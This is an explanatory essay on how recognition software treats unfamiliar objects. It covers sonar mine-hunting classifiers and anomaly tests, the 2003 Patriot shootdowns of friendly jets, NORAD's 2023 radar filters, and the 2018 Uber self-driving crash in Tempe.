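An autonomous underwater vehicle normally searches in long parallel lines. Its side-scan sonar sends pulses out to the left and right, and each pulse adds one line to an image, in which travel time gives the distance and echo strength gives the brightness. An object on the bottom shows up as a bright highlight followed by a dark shadow where it kept the sound from reaching the seabed, as Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*. On a flat bottom, the length of the shadow gives the object's height:

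h = H × L / (R + L)

Here H is the sonar's height above the seabed, R the horizontal distance to the object and L the length of the shadow. With the sonar 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre high casts a 1-metre shadow when it is 19 metres away and a 4-metre shadow when it is 76 metres away.

Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes of many successive pulses to act like one very long sonar, which preserves fine detail at long range. *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used imagery from MUSCLE, a vehicle of the NATO research centre CMRE that can image the seabed out to 140 metres. A detection program cut about 56,000 squares of seabed, each 5 metres across, from the imagery of thirteen naval exercises for a classifier to examine.

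McKay, Monga and Raj (2017), in *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification*, divide mine hunting into two phases. Speed matters most in the first, "search-classify-map", where the detector picks out anything that stands out from the bottom, with many false alarms, and the classifier sorts these contacts. In the second, "reacquire-identify-neutralize", accuracy matters most. A vehicle or diver returns to each suspicious contact and gets close enough to identify it, often with a camera, because cameras are useless at longer range in murky water.

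This order makes false alarms much easier to correct than missed mines, because the camera only inspects objects that the classifier has labelled as mines.

### Few labelled images, and conditions that change them

A classifier needs many different observations of each target. Blanford and Williams note in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that collecting more of them by experiment can be prohibitive. Someone has to lay dummy mines and run a vehicle past them at many angles and distances. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) found in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* that most of the datasets behind published sonar models were not public, although more open ones had appeared since 2023. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) has since added a large dataset from real marine surveys.

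Even an object that was in the training set can look new. According to Powarzyński and colleagues, its highlight and shadow depend on the sonar's frequency and height, the viewing angle, the type of seabed and how deeply the object is buried, among other things. Aubard and colleagues add differences between makes of sonar, and describe a windy mission in which a vehicle at the surface rolled, lifting its sonar out of the water. The gaps left black lines across the image, and the detection software missed a wall. People seem to cope much better with such changes. In *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, Gerg and Monga (2022) fooled neural networks with common imaging errors and new pairings of target and background, but human operators could easily interpret the same pictures.

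Powarzyński and colleagues measured how much this matters at sea, using three dummy mines (two of the Manta type and one cylinder) and two vehicles carrying the same model of sonar. They trained five detectors on 12,066 image patches from five missions, then tested them on two further missions with the same types of dummy mine. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the mines, boxes them accurately and ranks them above false alarms.

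| Test images | Best detector | Score on the two mine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the five training missions | Faster R-CNN | 0.568 |
| New mission A (21 targets) | SSD | 0.614 |
| New mission B (251 targets) | YOLOX | 0.084 |

A navy that chose its detector by the first row would have picked one that was not the best on either new mission. The result for mission A is uncertain because it rests on 21 targets and each detector was trained only once. But the drop in performance on mission B is too large to dismiss, and it happened without a new mine or a new model of sonar. Several conditions changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop.

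### Sparse reconstruction and an anomaly test

One early way to flag unknown objects was to try to rebuild the new image from old ones. McKay, Raj and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminative Sparsity for Sonar ATR*, put the training images into the columns of a matrix A and looked for weights x that reproduce the new image y while keeping the total weight small:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖y − Ax‖₂ < ε

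This tends to leave most weights at zero, hence the name "sparse". The program assigns the class whose images, on their own, reproduce y best. A familiar object should draw mainly on one class, whereas an unfamiliar one should borrow from several. With k classes, and s as the largest share of the weight held by any one class, the concentration index is

SCI = (k × s − 1) / (k − 1)

The score is 1 if one class has all the weight and 0 if all classes have equal weight. The program rejects any object that scores below a chosen threshold.

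The test images came from the US Naval Surface Warfare Center and showed simulated objects on real seabed backgrounds. The program knew blocks, cones, cylinders and spheres, while pipes and toruses (tyre shapes) served as the unknowns. The average index depended heavily on the number of training images:

| Object | 25 images per class | 45 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 0.501 | 0.745 |
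| Block | 0.478 | 0.683 |
| Cone | 0.169 | 0.471 |
| Sphere | 0.184 | 0.466 |
| Pipe (unknown) | 0.193 | 0.329 |
| Torus (unknown) | 0.173 | 0.195 |

With 25 images per class, the program scored the pipes as slightly more familiar than the cones and spheres. With 45, the average scores separated, but individual scores still overlapped, and thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25 rejected many cones and spheres that the program had labelled correctly. When it only had to classify known objects, it was over 95% accurate with just 20 images per class and beat a more conventional method based on image features. Like the aircraft classifiers described earlier, it was much better at telling known objects apart than at rejecting unknown ones.

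The 2017 version cuts each image into small patches and scores how strongly each patch supports the assigned class. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these scores with that of known members of the class. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and flags the image if chance is unlikely to explain the gap. McKay and colleagues trained the program on 40 images of each of the four known shapes, then showed it ten toruses. It labelled every one a sphere, but their patch scores centred on about 0.3, while those of real spheres lay mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The test flagged all ten toruses and none of 12 images of known objects.

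The result is perfect, but the sample is very small. Detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and falsely flagging none out of 12 is compatible with a false-flag rate as high as 22% (each at 95% confidence). The experiment also tested only one kind of unknown object, a shape with no close counterpart in the training set, and did not compare the anomaly test with any other.

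### Looking at what the network ignores

Null-space analysis can flag unfamiliar inputs from within an ordinary neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the changes to the input that do not affect the result make up the matrix's null space. For example, if a layer receives three features and gives the third zero weight, the inputs (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) produce the same output, so the classifier gives them the same label with the same confidence. But the ignored part accounts for none of the first input's length and 92% of the second's (12 out of 13). *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) turned this measure into a test that runs alongside classification in the same network, and noted that the ignored part can in theory grow without limit while the output stays the same.

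Cook, Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks*, applied the method to sonar contacts that are neither an expected target nor a familiar kind of false alarm. They adjusted the null space to hold as little information as possible, so if the layer ignores a large part of an input, that suggests something new. They found that the method detected unexpected objects better than similar methods, which Aubard and colleagues say included Self-Supervised Outlier Detection and ReAct. An unknown object, perhaps a mine shaped like a boulder, could still go undetected if it differs from the known classes only in features that the layer uses.

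A perceptual prior serves a different purpose from these methods, although surveys often list them together. *A Perceptual Metric Prior on Deep Latent Space* (Gerg and Cotner, 2023) adds a training term that pushes the network to arrange images by similarity roughly as a person would. Ordinary training lets a network rely on any feature that separates the classes, including accidental ones that disappear on a different seabed. The paper reports good performance on unfamiliar images from a real-world synthetic aperture dataset, even with little training data. The prior should help the network recognise a known mine in new surroundings, but it doesn't enable the network to classify an object as outside all the classes it was trained on.

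### Open-set recognition from a few examples

*External-Memory Networks for Low-Shot Learning of Targets in Forward-Looking-Sonar Imagery* (Sledge, Toole and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can report an object as unknown, using sonar that looks ahead of the vehicle. A first network marks any region that stands out from the seabed. The researchers rejected standard closed-set detectors such as YOLO for this step. A second network compares each region with stored examples and reports an unknown class if none match well. A person can then label the object. With ten to thirty examples per class, the system recognised known targets about as well as conventional networks trained on hundreds.

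Having few examples of some known objects makes open-set recognition harder, because a rare known object and an unknown one both look unfamiliar. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown object may also reject a rare mine. Jiao, Zhang and Zhang (2024) studied this problem in *Open-set recognition with long-tail sonar images*, where a few classes have many images and the rest have very few. Their training method, PLUD, raises the raw score of the correct class and lowers the scores of wrong classes.

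Aubard and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found only four papers on out-of-distribution sonar images. Two were by Jiao's group, one by Cook's group, and one by Gerg and Cotner. One of the two from Jiao's group helped with unknown objects only indirectly. The researchers tested their methods on different types of sonar and different data, so nobody can rank the methods from the published results.

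Work from 2026 has improved the handling of known objects more than unknown ones. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on only 1,170 unlabelled side-scan images. With added synthetic data, it scored 0.820 at sorting mine-like objects into three classes, against 0.810 for DINOv3, a much larger general-purpose image model. The result is useful where data are scarce, but it covers only a fixed list of classes. Powarzyński and colleagues state that their missions did not test unseen mine designs either.

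The absence of an "unknown" flag also does not confirm that the label is correct. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found with radar images that detecting unfamiliar inputs could not replace measuring the classifier's accuracy. Sonar images may behave differently, but it would be rash to assume so.

### What a wrong label costs

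Mistaking a mine for a rock may lead to the loss of a ship, which is far worse than inspecting a rock unnecessarily. Suppose a close inspection costs $5,000 and a missed mine costs $50 million (both figures are invented). By the same rule as for the container, inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mine exceeds 1 in 10,000. A classifier that assigns 97% probability to "rock" leaves 3% for everything else. If even one-hundredth of that 3% belongs to mines, the probability of a mine is 3 in 10,000, which is still above the threshold.

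Taken at face value, this would mean inspecting almost everything, which would defeat the purpose of having a classifier. Inspecting rocks also takes time away from searching, so a navy needs a quicker way than close inspection to check the doubtful cases.

### A second pass, or an operator

The usual candidate is another sonar pass from a different angle. A vehicle moving at 3.5 knots covers a 300-metre detour in just under three minutes. If a survey produces 1,000 contacts and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the extra passes take about half an hour. At 22%, the upper limit consistent with McKay's 12 images, they take ten hours.

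In *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026) examined 12,686 patches around a Norwegian coral reef that a synthetic aperture sonar had imaged two to four times, with a median difference in bearing of 91°. They used DINOv3 to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity between embeddings of the same patch averaged 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than embeddings of different patches. Software that tries to match a contact between passes by its appearance would therefore often fail, and should rely mainly on position.

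The same embeddings still distinguished coral from other seabed well. A randomly chosen coral patch scored higher than a patch without coral 93% of the time. Yet the coral decisions on two looks at the same patch agreed only slightly more than they would if the errors were independent (0.38 against 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging for second passes, since a mistake from one angle hardly predicts a mistake from another. Ten camera frames of the same container offered no such benefit. However, coral had thousands of labelled examples, and a classifier with no category for an object may be wrong from every angle, so a second "rock" result should not automatically cancel an "unknown" flag.

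If doubt remains, the vehicle can record the contact as unresolved and continue its survey. This is a safer fallback than most machines have, because the vehicle rarely has to decide within seconds about a mine on the seabed beside its track. The navy ends up with less cleared area and keeps ships out of the unresolved part until someone has inspected the contact. The fallback fails only if the final map shows unresolved contacts as clear.

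Unrecognised contacts usually go to an operator, who may see the images only after the vehicle returns, since underwater communication is slow. Gerg and Monga's results support this handover, because their operators could easily read the images that misled the networks. But operators who receive hundreds of "unknown" contacts, nearly all of them rocks, may stop looking carefully, since people tend to discount alarms that are usually false. McKay's anomaly tests did not measure this effect, because they used stored images with no operator involved. If two of 1,000 contacts were mines of a new design, the operator would have to find them among about 220 false flags at a 22% false-flag rate, or about ten at a 1% rate.

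However, Powarzyński and colleagues note that trained people still do most of the interpretation of side-scan imagery, so checking even 220 flagged contacts could be less work than reviewing the whole survey. The objection is strongest against a system that sends every flag straight to a person. A second pass can remove some flags first, and software can rank the rest by how much harm a mistake would do and group those that look alike. In a design like that of Sledge and colleagues, an operator's label can also become a new stored example, so the same kind of lobster pot doesn't have to be flagged on every survey. The risk is that a tired operator labels a new type of mine as a lobster pot, and the system then confidently classifies the next mine of that type as a lobster pot too.

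## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the unidentified objects of 2023

A mine-hunting vehicle can mark a doubtful contact as unresolved and continue its survey, but an air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. A wrong decision can kill people, either by bringing down a friendly aircraft or by letting a missile through. In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq after reporting incoming missiles. Twenty years later, the command that monitors North American airspace had nearly the opposite problem, because its radar filters had been discarding small, slow objects before any operator saw them.

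### The loss of Tornado ZG710

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software classifies each track and shows the operators a matching symbol. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in the invasion was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

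Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began to descend, the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query, received no reply and launched an interceptor, which hit the aircraft at about 17,900 feet. The crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

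The Tornado counts as an unrecognised object, even though everyone involved knew what a Tornado was, because the software could not reliably tell this descending jet from a missile. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might miss a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly, but the broad ones matched an aircraft that was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its own base.

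### A missing reply

In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station sends a coded query, and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted version. There was also an encrypted version, Mode 4.

The identification exchange failed at both ends. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. The Board believed that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode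 1 either.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) can only identify friends. An enemy missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly jet whose transponder has failed, and a battery without the right codes cannot get a valid reply from any aircraft. The lack of a valid reply therefore does not confirm that an object is hostile.

Patriot's software counted a missing IFF reply among the characteristics of a hostile missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol, sent a query and took the lack of a reply as confirmation would therefore have counted the missing reply twice. The crew could easily have thought that two sources agreed, because the flight profile matched a missile's and the query had turned up nothing to contradict it.

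Silence is some evidence that an object is a missile, because most friendly aircraft reply. A missile never replies, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft if 1% of friendly transponders fail, and 10 times as likely if 10% fail. But silence cannot distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft whose transponder has already failed, and repeating the query does not help, because neither will ever reply.

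The flight profile has the same weakness if the criteria are broad. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign. Suppose that Iraq also fired one anti-radiation missile, that it met the criteria, and that transponder failures were no more common on flights with a missile-like profile than on others. The percentages in the first two columns are invented:

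| Friendly flights with a missile-like profile | Friendly flights with a silent transponder | Friendly flights with both | Chance that a track with both is the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1% | 1% | 4 | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 41 | 2% |

The same two observations can make a missile likely or very unlikely, depending on how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how often their equipment fails. The last row may be realistic. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The assumption of one missile may also be too high. The list of Iraq's munitions that a US Central Command spokesperson gave Arms Control Today for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* included ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile.

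### One minute, and a battery on its own

Other information could have outweighed the missing reply, but the battery had little access to it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the missing links had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. If so, the late equipment weakened two safeguards that might seem independent, the Mode 1 check and the wider view of the airspace.

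This isolation was not unusual. The Defense Science Board judged that the links and software air-defence systems needed to share and match their tracks were "simply not there", although it observed that people tend to assume the systems do this routinely.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article published by The Cove, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight. Their training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

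### The F/A-18 and two batteries that agreed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. With the launchers on standby, the system could stay in that mode but could not launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was meant to give people time for a second look. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

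On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all watching the same missile. Two interceptors were soon launched at the jet, and its pilot died.

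Central Command's summary does not explain why the jet looked like a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on how software development contributes to military accidents, attributes the error to "ghost tracks". When Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory. If so, the second battery's report was very weak confirmation, because a second radar nearby helped create the false track.

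Hawley also blames a false track caused by radar interference, but he describes the launch differently. The Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles fired. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. They were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

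There isn't enough public information to establish which version is right. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its summary there is often too little data to establish exact causes. But if Hawley is right, the standby precaution had a simple design flaw, because one command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire.

### What changed afterwards

The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, immediately made the most drastic change by barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

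The RAF's remedies were modest but directly addressed the ambiguity of a silent transponder. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. Procedures already existed for flying with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could not use them because they did not know theirs had failed. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

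The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing and more operator control over Patriot. It argued for more control because Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war had involved nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly traffic was far lighter.

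The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews how to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Testing alone was not enough in 2003. According to *Machine Failing*, pre-war tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

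### Radar filters and the objects of February 2023

Patriot's missile criteria were too broad, but the radar filters of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, screened out too much. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained the filters at a press briefing on 12 February 2023, transcribed in the Pentagon's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Operators can set "velocity gates" that discard returns below a chosen speed. They can also filter by altitude and, according to FlightGlobal, by size. Without such filters, wildlife and clouds would trigger constant alerts.

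A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a velocity gate can discard it along with the birds. The gate is in effect a crude classifier that treats slow objects as unimportant. Because it removes the radar return itself, operators have no track to question. Four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States undetected at the time, according to a previous briefing summarised in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023).

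NORAD changed its radar settings after a large Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent and a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. A reporter asked VanHerck why NORAD had not done so the previous August, when officials briefed Congress on the balloon programme, and he replied that it had not seen a need. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said in a briefing transcribed by CNN (2023) that NORAD had altered the filters and the gain, which is how strongly the radar amplifies faint echoes. He said NORAD was seeing more objects partly because "we're looking for more".

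The number of unknown tracks can therefore rise sharply without any change in the sky. Suppose 1,000 slow objects pass a radar in a day, of which 990 are birds or patches of weather and ten are balloons. If the old filter passes 1% of them and the new one passes 20%, operators go from about ten unexplained tracks a day to 200. They now see two balloons a day, where on most days they saw none, but they also have 198 other tracks to sort out because the wider filter doesn't identify what it lets through.

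The objects were hard to identify. On 11 February, NORAD picked up a radar contact over Canada, about 70 miles north of the US border, and sent F-15s to look for it as it crossed into Montana. It was getting dark, and the fighters could not receive the ground radar's track because they had no data link in that area. They found nothing, the radar operators lost the contact, and civilian air traffic control had never seen it. NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object, and the next day a fighter shot it down over Lake Huron.

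It was the third such object in three days, after one off Alaska and one over the Yukon. VanHerck had judged that none of them posed a military threat. He could open fire on his own authority only in response to a hostile act, such as launching a missile, or hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into an attacking position. Being unidentified was not enough, so the decision went to political leaders, who weighed the danger to airliners, the possibility of spying and the risk to people below. The Chinese balloon had flown above civilian traffic, so officials could wait to shoot it down until it was over water. The smaller objects flew lower, at heights where an airliner might hit one.

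Officials said they had acted out of "an abundance of caution", but it is debatable how cautious the shootdowns were. *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says* (Copp, 2023) reported that the first missile fired at the Lake Huron object missed and fell into the water. Days later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unsatisfying answers about possibly ‘benign balloons’ leave congressional critics frustrated*, searchers had found no debris, and the objects may well have been harmless. Still, officials had hours to decide and knew they had not identified the objects. Their decision to fire was not the result of software classifying an unknown object as hostile.

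### Why holding fire is not the same as braking

A car can brake for an unknown object once it knows that something solid is in its path, but a weapon needs to know what the object is, because firing is justified only against certain classes. When the class is uncertain, the car should still brake and the weapon should hold fire. A rule that treats every unknown as a hazard would make a car cautious, but it would be very dangerous in a missile battery, which could fire at objects it had not identified.

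Soldiers have a serious objection to making "wait" the rule, because waiting also gets people killed. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to seek approval from a higher command, and Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who check every launch. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. When the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, it "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words, and this did no harm only because no more missiles came.

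Both dangers were present in Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. An Iranian attack on the port of Shuaiba killed six American soldiers. Kuwaiti forces then shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. The Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles, and adds that the deaths at the port had already raised tension. A rule that always favoured waiting would be hard to defend to people who had just lost colleagues in an attack.

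But the objection is much stronger for some tracks than for others. If several independent sensors show an object on a ballistic path towards a town, delay is dangerous and further checks are unlikely to change the answer. The Tornado's classification rested on broad criteria and a missing reply, and a short delay would probably have corrected it. The container's cost-based threshold still applies in principle, but firing and waiting can both kill people, so the decision depends largely on how quickly the evidence is improving and how late an interceptor can be launched and still work.

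Patriot crews could also hold fire without knowing exactly what an object was. Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to land. The track's position and velocity were enough for that decision, as they are when a car decides whether to brake.

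## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: an object whose class kept changing

Position and velocity would also have been enough for the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 mph. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. In that time the software switched back and forth between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and after each switch it did not use its record of where she had been.

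The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds exact speeds, distances and conclusions. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on its roof, eight radars and cameras. Uber's software drove the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit, Uber had mapped the route in advance, and the car was within the company's 45 mph limit for testing. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so, as with the kangaroo, no fault triggered a slowdown.

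### From first detection to impact

Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand kerb. She crossed the space where two turning lanes begin, then the left through lane, before entering the right lane, where the car was. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the final report, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Class | Predicted path |
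|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 49 m | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 47 m | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
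| 1.5 | 28 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; suppression ends, alert sounds |

The car slowed slightly shortly before the crash, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

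### How the software lost her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the positions where the sensors had already detected it and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was and did not treat it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

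The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. A person pushing a bicycle at night probably looked partly like two of the listed classes, but not enough like either.

Without a history, a moving object looks stationary. The software calculates velocity from the change in position over time, so it needs at least two positions, and straight after a reset it has only one. The next few readings give only a rough velocity. If each lidar position has a typical error of 10 centimetres (an assumed figure), two readings 0.1 seconds apart give a velocity with an error of about 1.4 metres a second, roughly walking speed. With readings a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres a second. If an object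 changes class every few tenths of a second, its history is never long enough to show that it is moving at walking speed.

The handover between sensors caused a similar loss. Radar had estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object. The radar estimate might not have helped much, because radar measures how fast something approaches, and she was walking across its view.

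Keeping the history might not have been enough. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed "bicycle" and the software had a growing history to use. Herzberg walked more than a metre and a half sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a path along the left lane. The NTSB notes that path prediction used many factors not listed in the agency's timeline, but the goal assigned to "bicycle" seems to have outweighed the evidence of her sideways movement.

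*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for formal requirements that a computer can check, such as a rule that an object tracked as a cyclist must not be reclassified as a pedestrian two frames later. Uber's software would have failed a test for consistent classes, and that failure might have prompted someone to fix it. But software that classified Herzberg as a bicycle for the whole 5.6 seconds would have passed, and might still have predicted that she would stay in the left lane.

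### What her track would have shown

The final report gives enough measurements to work out how fast she was walking. At 5.6 seconds she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb. She had therefore walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 metres a second. Over her whole path to the point of impact she averaged about 1.7 metres a second, so her pace was brisk and fairly steady.

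Suppose the software had kept and used the lidar positions from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. At the end of that second she was about 5.5 metres from the kerb, and the car was 4.2 seconds away. Her predicted position when the car arrived would have been

5.5 + 1.7 × 4.2 ≈ 12.6 metres

The car's lane ran from 10.2 to 14.3 metres, so this puts her near the middle of it. Any speed estimate between 1.1 and 2.1 metres a second would have put her in that lane, so the error could have been much larger than 0.14. The software would not have needed to classify her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or anything else to predict this.

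There was also plenty of room to stop. At 45 mph a car travels 20.1 metres a second, and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

d = v² / 2a = 20.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

At first detection the car was 107 metres away, more than three times the 29-metre stopping distance. That distance assumes full braking from the first instant, but Uber limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under that limit, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop. It could still have stopped in time if it had started braking as late as 2.2 seconds before impact. If it had started 4.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed steady braking of only 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of the maximum.

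The prediction assumes that she would keep walking. Many pedestrians stop at the edge of a lane to let a car pass, and a car that braked hard for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and possibly dangerous to follow. But slowing gently at 80 metres delays the car by a few seconds and is easy to reverse. Her velocity is also a better reason for caution than the label "unknown". If the car assumed that every unknown object might set off at walking pace, it would have to slow down for each bin beside the road. Measuring velocity lets it distinguish a bin from someone walking, even if it can't classify either.

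### Whether a car needs classes at all

The crash led some engineers to ask why the car classified objects before avoiding them. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Driscoll (2019) saw a need for only two classes: objects that are dangerous to hit, and objects, such as plastic bags, that are too light to matter. Peter Ladkin, whose message Driscoll was answering, observed that Uber's resets left no room for a rule that applies whenever the car is about to hit something, whatever it is.

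That argument is strong for Tempe but too broad as a general rule, because classes do improve tracking. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gives each class its own Kalman filter settings for how unpredictably such objects move and how inaccurately the sensors measure them. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, this improved tracking and substantially reduced identity switches, in which the tracker confuses one object with another. A tracker can use classes this way without depending on them. If the class changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the tracker can load the bicycle settings and keep the position and velocity it already has.

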